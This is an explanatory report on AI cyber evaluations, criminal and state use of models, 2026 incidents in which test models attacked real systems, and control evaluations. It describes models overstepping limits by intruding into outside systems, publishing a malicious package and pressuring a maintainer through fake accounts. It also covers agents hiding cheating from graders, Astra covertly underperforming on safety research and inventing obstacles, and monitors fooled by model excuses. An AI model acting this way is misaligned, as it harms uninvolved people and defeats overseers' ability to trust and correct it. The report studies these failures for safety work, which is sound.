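Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its most capable cyber models to date, though Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, another exploitation test, compared with Astra's 42.4%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to finishing AISI's 32-step range.

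The narrow tasks are now so easy that they no longer separate the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest of the six would take an expert about 12 hours.

Astra's drop from 100% to 39% on newer flaws could mean it had seen the older ones during training. OpenAI built the newer set because of this worry, but its 20 flaws are all serious ones in a browser's JavaScript engine and may also be harder. Memorised answers are a problem for measuring a model's ability but matter less for measuring danger, because an attacker can use an exploit whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The agent that attacked a European telecommunications company used flaws from 2013 and 2020.

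OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in multiple well-protected systems without a human directing each step. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular based their conclusions on different tests. In one OpenAI test, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit against the hardened core of an operating system. The exploit gives more control to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would still need another way in.

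### Four campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of how attackers divide work between people and models. The first operation in the table comes from its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the other three come from its September 2026 misuse report.

| Operation | What people did | What Claude did | What became cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
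| Chinese state-sponsored group | Chose targets, built the system that ran the agents, approved each escalation | Mapped networks, exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords, sorted data | Skilled labour during a break-in |
| Russian espionage group | Chose targets, refined the agents' instructions | Set up phishing, rebuilt detected malware, extracted data | Replacing malware that defenders had learned to recognise |
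| ShinyHunters affiliates | Set general goals, made extortion demands | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts, copied data | Understanding an unfamiliar network |
| Group in Hunan, China | Built the workflows, directed some break-ins closely | Searched products for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, gathered intelligence | Finding flaws and writing exploits |

The Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 and got into a handful. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based the estimate on evidence such as the speed and number of requests, so it probably leaves out much of the time the group spent building its system.

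The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. It also had to check Claude's work, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. In April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected this campaign, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish its 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had taken earlier models' failure on the range as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

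The Russian group, which Anthropic links to the known espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if one did, altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to create extra work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted that work back to defenders, "at least in theory", but it doesn't say how often the rebuilt malware worked or for how long.

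The ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with stolen credentials. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the operators went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to Claude.

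The Hunan group targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic describes several operators in the group's exploit-writing operation and identified two of them as students, whereas CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to two undergraduates. In one month, one of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a security product, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the possible flaws in network equipment were real.

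This group most closely resembles the attacker in exploit tests, though some of its break-ins started with weak or stolen passwords. The ShinyHunters affiliates resemble that attacker least, because someone with a working login rarely needs to exploit a new flaw.

### What Google saw

Google has different evidence about attackers, because it can see misuse of its Gemini models and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for customers. In February 2026, Google reported that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building AI agents.

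In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. The criminals planned to use it on many victims, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone. An exploit test would count that as a complete success, but the criminals still needed a valid username and password to use it.

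The same report found that attackers most often used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. More autonomous attacks soon followed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run AI agents. The criminal gave the agents a simple prompt and prepared instructions. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations.

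By November, Google was announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes a security product. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"* that the company had raised its threat level to "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also said that some attackers' agents study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack without human help. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attackers were exploiting unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, not using groundbreaking methods.

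### Why counts of incidents aren't rates of attack

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks involving AI as of 17 November 2026. It separates cases where AI only assisted a person from those where AI carried out part of the attack.

| Year | Reported cases | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

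These figures count published reports, not attacks. The expected number of reports is roughly

reports = attacks × n × r × p

Here n is the chance that someone notices an attack, r is the chance that they then recognise the AI's role, and p is the chance that they publish. If any of these rises, the number of reports rises too, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

The reported share can also mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers used AI in 10,000 attacks in both 2025 and 2026, and that AI did attack work in 1,000 of them each year. The 2025 figures would result if 1.3% of those 1,000 attacks and 0.7% of the other 9,000 became public. If those rates rose to 7.9% and 1.1% in 2026, the reported share would nearly triple even if attackers did nothing differently. Something like this could happen because AI companies now look for autonomous attacks and tend to publish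 the most novel ones.

A change in reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Over the same months, Google's reports went from describing early interest to describing working attacks, and anyone can now download frameworks that coordinate hacking agents. But the size of the real increase is unknown. Only 57 of the 289 cases had accounts from two or more independent publishers, and the site graded 33 as "suspected".

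The record also includes crimes that cyber tests leave out. All five cases from 2023 involved a faked voice or face. ExploitBench, for example, does not measure whether a model can clone a voice well enough to fool a clerk on the phone.

### Measuring the cost of each step

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose measuring where AI makes an attack cheaper. The team, from Google DeepMind, argues that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of steps that used to need a lot of time or expertise. Its method has four stages:

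1. Choose a set of typical attacks. The team drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and chose seven types, such as phishing and malware.
2. Find the expensive steps, or bottlenecks, in each type.
3. Test how far a model reduces the time, expertise or failures at those steps.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacking.

To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks without AI, broken down into the seven steps of a standard description of a cyberattack. A step counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

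| Step | Meaning | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studying the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Preparing malware or an exploit | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Getting it to the victim | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Using a flaw to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Making the access last | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directing the hijacked machines | 6.4% | 3 |
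| Actions on objectives | Stealing data or doing damage | 17.6% | 5 |

A simple way to calculate the total saving is

saving = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇

where s is a step's share of the original cost and r is the fraction by which AI reduces the cost of that step. Halving the cost of weaponisation saves about 18% of the total, while making exploitation completely free saves less than 10%. This doesn't make exploit tests irrelevant, because writing the exploit is usually part of weaponisation. But a model could also save an attacker a lot by studying targets or sorting stolen data, and exploit tests don't measure either.

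The shares are rough. Only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and the researchers picked attacks with exceptionally large effects. Including the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the last step's average share from 11.0% to 17.6%. A ShinyHunters affiliate who starts with a stolen login has very different costs from those of the attacks studied.

The Russian group's campaign shows how the method could guide a test, and also what it leaves out. Claude helped the group with reconnaissance by building lists of targets, with weaponisation by rebuilding malware, with delivery by setting up phishing sites, and with the last step by extracting and organising hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic gives no costs, so nobody outside the group can calculate the saving. However, the experts priced each attack once, whereas spies have to keep their malware working for months.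 If B is the cost of building the malware, R the cost of rebuilding it and d the number of times defenders detect it, the total is

T = B + dR

As an invented example, suppose the malware costs $200,000 to build and $20,000 to rebuild after each detection, and defenders detect it 30 times. The total is $800,000. An AI model that cuts the building cost by 90% reduces the total to $620,000, but one that cuts the rebuilding cost by 90% reduces it to $260,000. An attacker who faces good defenders may therefore value evasion more than a new exploit.

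Rodriguez and colleagues found that cyber tests often overlook evasion and lasting access. Irregular tests evasion, the one skill on which Astra barely improved. Astra's success rate of 52% per attempt could still be very useful to spies who can test their malware on a copy of the security product and try again after each failure. But retrying doesn't always work. Astra never solved two of Irregular's 22 short tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks because it always succeeded at the other two kinds. For the Russian group, a more relevant test would measure how long an expert takes, with and without the model, to get detected malware past security software again, and how long the malware then stays hidden.

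### How realistic the assumptions are

Testing a model alone assumes too weak an attacker. In the Chinese campaign, people spent only minutes on each decision, but that was long enough to reject a false lead or stop an agent from wasting hours. The Hunan group ran many agents at once and saved target lists, passwords and instructions between sessions. AISI uses a simple agent and, on its narrow tasks, limits how much text the model can process. It acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do.

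Cyber evaluations can also assume more access to a model than attackers appear to have. OpenAI measured Astra's highest cyber scores without the safeguards on the public version, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. As far as Anthropic knows, the attackers in its report used weaker models. The highest scores are therefore better evidence of what attackers may do later than of what they do now.

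Attackers may not have to wait long for open-weight models to catch up. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, although it cautions that they may take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability. Open-weight models are also cheap. A long attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 didn't get as far as the best closed models, but an attacker could afford many attempts.

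Starting inside the network is fairly realistic for ShinyHunters affiliates, who had working credentials before they started. The absence of defenders is harder to justify. Real companies have software that blocks suspicious programs and people who can shut down a stolen account, so a model that sets off alarms at every step might never finish the attack. But defenders help only if they react in time. If an attacker gains full control in three hours and the security team responds the next morning, an undefended range is a reasonable approximation.

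AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. It has also tried models on a more realistic target, a test copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff and several models found real problems in the platform, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help find weaknesses in a defended system, though the models were working with the people who ran it, which an intruder couldn't do.

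Most test targets also stay the same throughout the test. Real targets change as their owners install updates, and each update can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can study an update and try to exploit the flaw before owners install it. The newer version of ExploitBench comes closer to this situation because it uses recent flaws. Its score measures whether the model succeeds, but an attacker also needs to know whether the model can succeed before most owners update.

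Cyber evaluations and real attacks differ most in what counts as success. In its September report, Anthropic argues that AI's effect across a whole attack is a more pronounced risk than its ability to write exploits at scale. Yet for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports AISI's ranges and five cyber capability tests of its own, four of which are mainly about finding or exploiting flaws. Its automated tests of cyber safeguards also use mostly simple tasks that are "not representative of real cyber usage", as the company told SC Media.

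A criminal who has exploited a flaw still has to find something valuable, copy it without being stopped, and turn it into money. ShinyHunters affiliates had a system for each step, including channels for selling data and pressuring victims. In one case they published stolen material to push a technology provider into paying, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the provider paid. A model that helps with these steps could make crime more profitable even if it doesn't get better at exploiting flaws.

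### Whether attackers still need skill

Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best evidence is a lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media with stolen keys. With Claude's help, he developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it on at least four sites. He also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic says attacks like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

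The French-speaking ShinyHunters suspect also supports the claim in one respect. He carelessly exposed the address of one of his own servers and the passwords to some of his tools, but still broke into several organisations. Google's six-hour attack supports the claim too, because the operator could leave the troubleshooting to agents.

But several of the attackers in these cases had considerable skill or resources. The Russian group appears to be an experienced intelligence operation, and the Chinese group in the 2025 campaign was well resourced. The hacktivist built his own tool to search for exposed keys. One of the students in Hunan had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Anthropic's selected cases also leave out the beginners who failed. The Cisco and Cambridge researchers, who looked at more ordinary users, both found that skill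 still largely determined what people achieved with AI.

One possible explanation for these findings is that AI replaces skilled labour more easily than skilled judgment. One competent person can now do work that used to need a team. This is a serious change because there are many more competent individuals than competent teams. Someone who can't tell a real password from one the AI invented, or a valuable database from a worthless one, gains less. The difference between what skilled and unskilled attackers gain may be shrinking, since the invented passwords date from 2025 and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

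Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no record of what the same people would have achieved without AI. A trial could make that comparison by giving beginners and experienced hackers the same defended network to attack, with and without a model, and measuring how much data they take before the defenders stop them. If beginners with a model did as well as experts without one, that would support Anthropic's claim about uplift much more strongly than a collection of successful attacks can.

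## Is the misbehaving model assumed in control evaluations like the ones seen so far?

The misbehaving model assumed in control evaluations is mostly unlike the ones seen so far. It has a goal of its own and hides it from the people who oversee it. Most of the models that broke the rules in the 2026 incidents were trying to finish a task someone had given them, and they did so recklessly and often in plain view. The closest match is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on some safety research without saying so, but its motive seems to have been ethical doubt rather than a plan to escape control.

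Control evaluations assume a model that wants something its developer doesn't. The model knows or suspects that people and other AI systems check its work, and it is capable enough to plan around those checks. It weighs the likely gain from an attack against the risk of being caught, and attacks only when the odds are good. It has strong reason to be patient, because a developer who catches it can retrain it or switch it off, so a long record of good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe.

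In a control evaluation, a red team of people or models plays the misbehaving model. Astra did this on instruction in OpenAI's sabotage test. The result therefore doesn't show whether the real model is hostile.

### What the models did

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards that the public versions have, to measure what the models could do.

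Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Each model was given a capture-the-flag puzzle and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one leaked a password or key that Mythos 5 used to enter a company's live database.

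The other three cases began when something went wrong with the puzzle. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and it broke into an unrelated system nearby. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs, and in one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to stop didn't work, and the model eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

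AISI had given its models internet access on purpose. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two puzzles, according to Willison, a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

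In the OpenAI case, many agents running two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. This was the attack that the company's own cloud model refused to help investigate. An internal research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were working on separate test tasks, but they used a shared software store as a message board to exchange passwords, tools and requests for help. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

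In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during ordinary research work. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research to make models more capable, but about 10% when it was framed as safety research.

### Mostly trying to finish the task

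The Hugging Face agents wanted the answers to their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and went to get them.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to access it, copied it, and earned full credit. Over the training runs that led to the research model, cheating became more common, and so did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems when the expected tools didn't work.

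Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its cases. Its best evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through the record under changed conditions. They gave the internal research model an official way to give up without penalty, and it did so within four turns in every replay that began just after its target shut down. A model looking for a chance to break into companies would have had little reason to quit so quickly, unless it suspected a trap.

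A configuration mistake also left AISI's puzzles with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

Astra's motive was different, because it did badly on tasks it could do. OpenAI linked this performance gap to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. OpenAI accepts that Astra would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors.

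Some earlier Claude models did refuse openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models often declined to help. A refusal is inconvenient, but the developer knows the work hasn't been done.

### What they believed about their targets

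All the hacking agents had been told to hack something, so if they thought their victims were part of the exercise, the incidents look more like accidents than attacks.

In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets apparently because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

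Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way only about 1% of the time. The researchers also asked the model, at many points in the record, whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it settled on its plan, it said yes in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said yes, although nothing it had seen justified the change.

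Making the internet look more real made Mythos 5 more willing to mention possible harm but didn't change what it did. Telling it plainly that the connected system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. A reminder to attack only the named targets worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after the model had worked for three more turns.

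AISI's replays gave a more worrying result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's progress notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would hurt someone real. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

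Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue.

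Opus 4.7 made a simpler mistake. It seems to have assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach from the test network. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was forbidden, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

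### Planning and concealment

The agents could plan. After settling on its plan, Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions before publishing the package, most of them while trying to register an account. The OpenAI agents developed rules for their message board to sort messages, address one another and avoid undoing each other's work. In one of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 left its own account details in public for other agents taking the same test and wrote instructions for coordinating, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

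But the agents didn't wait for a good moment to act or try very hard to avoid detection. In early July, the OpenAI agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed, which led staff to discover that the agents had taken it over. A model trying to stay hidden would have used the server less heavily.

Some of the models tried to hide their misbehavior, but whom they tried to deceive varied by case. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. In AISI's worst run, the agent deceived outsiders. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Some of the OpenAI agents tried to alter or erase records of their work to hide their cheating from automated graders. These attempts never affected the logs the graders used, and the agents described them openly in their chain of thought. OpenAI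 found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers.

Astra came closer to the assumed model because it misled the people it was working for. Its work looked like an honest failure, and a manager who reads one disappointing piece of work can't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 16% one, an evaluator needs about 490 graded items of each kind, even if the items are independent.

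### Who noticed

People found most of these incidents through ordinary security work or by chance. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched old records. It missed the January Opus 4.6 case in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August.

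OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a test run in which agents were probing the internal network, but the people on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI took the damaged server offline and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing restarted on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way out. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

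Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught its three main cases. A new monitor that can stop a run as it happens reliably caught all three. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards and was designed mainly to catch deliberate sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the case of the internal research model, the same monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model hadn't mentioned the harm.

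OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research, which staff had noticed for themselves.

| Case | Apparent aim | Hidden from overseers? | View of the target | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model assumed in control evaluations | Its own, against the developer's wishes | Yes, deliberately | Knows what is real | The test measures whether they would |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Finish the task | No sign of it | Simulated, or real but permitted | Search of old records |
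| AISI's worst run | Finish the task | Mainly deceived outsiders | Said the maintainer was simulated | Unusual network traffic |
| Hugging Face break-in | Get the test answers | Tried to fool automated graders | Treated as a likely source of answers | Security alerts, after the victim's announcement |
| Astra's safety research | Probably to avoid work it had doubts about | Yes | No outside target | Staff noticed; monitors mostly didn't |

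### Why assume the worst anyway

Nobody can check a model's motives directly. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question promised that its operators wouldn't read the answer, and 13% of the time when it didn't. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that they were real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. But a model with a hidden goal would also say that it was only trying to finish its task, and if researchers with full access to Mythos 5 can't settle what it believed, they can't rule out such a goal in a model that is better at hiding one.

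Later models may behave differently, and not always better. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated puzzles like the one in the incident and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
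| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's models behaved worse with each release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) likewise reports that Astra, tested before its public release, attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also suspected much more often that the puzzle was a test of their alignment, so they may have become better behaved in general or only better at recognising tests. Astra's attack rate could be misleading in the opposite direction, because in 89% of its runs it correctly concluded that the results it saw were fake, and it might act differently on the real internet.

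The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including creating a fake identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account, and not because they thought an attack was wrong. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone further.

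A rare failure could also be very serious, and a large search that finds nothing can't rule it out. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. But suppose a model secretly worked against the company in some runs, and hid so well that the search had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each one. Finding none would then show, with 95% confidence, only that there were fewer than about 3,000 such runs. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that did harm without going online, or one that quietly did bad work.

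### What the assumption can miss

The argument against assuming a scheming model is that testers who prepare for one may neglect reckless models, unclear instructions and badly isolated tests, which caused most of the trouble in 2026. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI incident as more about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic similarly believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

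Many of the remedies were simple. A working way for the model to give up would probably have ended at least two of Anthropic's four cases, and a clear statement of what was off limits would probably have ended the Opus 4.7 case. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. These remedies wouldn't stop a model determined to defeat its overseers, so there is little reason to measure their effect in a control evaluation.

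The red team has to try everything a careless model might do before defenders of the worst-case approach can conclude that oversight strong enough for a schemer will also stop a careless model. For example, Anthropic's sabotage monitor accepted Mythos 5's excuse that everything was simulated. A clever schemer could have written the same excuse, and the monitor would have accepted it, but a red team that pictures a liar may not think to test an excuse that the model half believes.

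The two pictures also lead to different work in training. Anthropic had some exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting this. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more useful. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Better monitoring might have caught some of the results of this reasoning, but it wouldn't have made the model less inclined to talk itself into an attack.

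The two efforts don't have to compete, because a sealed test environment limits both reckless and scheming models. OpenAI now plans for several independent barriers because agents may break any one of them. The objection is strongest when people treat a good result in a control evaluation as evidence of general safety. Better detection of schemers wouldn't have helped much on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had an alarm and a correct diagnosis two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue.

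### When the red team is weaker than the model

A control evaluation gives an upper bound on the danger only if the red team is at least as capable as the model it stands in for. Otherwise the red team's success rate is only a lower bound, and a more capable model could do much better.

The incidents suggest that this gap is real. The OpenAI agents found flaws in the software store that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and after staff blocked one set of routes, the agents found another. AISI employs experts in this kind of attack and had been testing models for years, yet Mythos 5's conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". A human red team could have tested against these methods only if it had thought of them first.

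A model used as its own red team has the same ability as the adversary it stands in for, but it may not make the same effort. Finding ways past monitors is close to the work that OpenAI thinks Astra had reason to refuse, and Astra tended to underperform on safety research without saying so. If a model's red-team results fell in the same proportion, from 16 to 10, a test would show 10% of sabotage getting through when the true rate was 16%. OpenAI hasn't reported that this happened in its sabotage test of Astra, but a model that underperforms on such a test makes oversight look better than it is, whatever its reason.

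### Why the risk still looks low

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The evaluation group METR examined that claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

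METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied, because of some examples that the public version left out.

A rough formula shows why the reason for a low estimate matters:

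risk = m × c × f

Here m is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, c is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. As an invented example, suppose m is 10%, c is 0.1% and f is 50%. The risk is then 1 in 20,000. If a more capable model raises c to 10% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 200.

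In practice f would probably rise too, because a model that is better at causing harm is likely to be better at getting past monitors. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, so a risk that is low only because models are limited will stay low only until they succeed. A control evaluation is meant to show whether f will be small enough then, and it can do so only if its red team is as capable as those future models.

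## How should an evaluation choose its adversary?

An evaluation should test against the adversary whose success or failure could change the decision it informs. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider intelligence services, because it can't take the files back. One deciding whether to pay for a better chatbot filter may learn more from testing against a criminal group that buys accounts. AI developers explain some of their choices of adversary in safety frameworks, which set out in advance what would make a model dangerous and what protection it would then need.

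### Which attackers developers name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, assumes stronger adversaries as models become more capable:

| What the model could do | Whom safeguards should stop |
|---|---|
| Help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and "relatively small teams" |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones | "Well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" |
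| Carry out serious sabotage where people rely on it heavily | The model itself |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Any user, including those backed by "top-tier states"; insiders up to the chief executive; the model itself |

A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The second column is what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For new chemical and biological weapons, its own plan is to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with a basic technical background. So the minimum protections Anthropic promises were designed for a much weaker adversary than the one it recommends that the industry stop.

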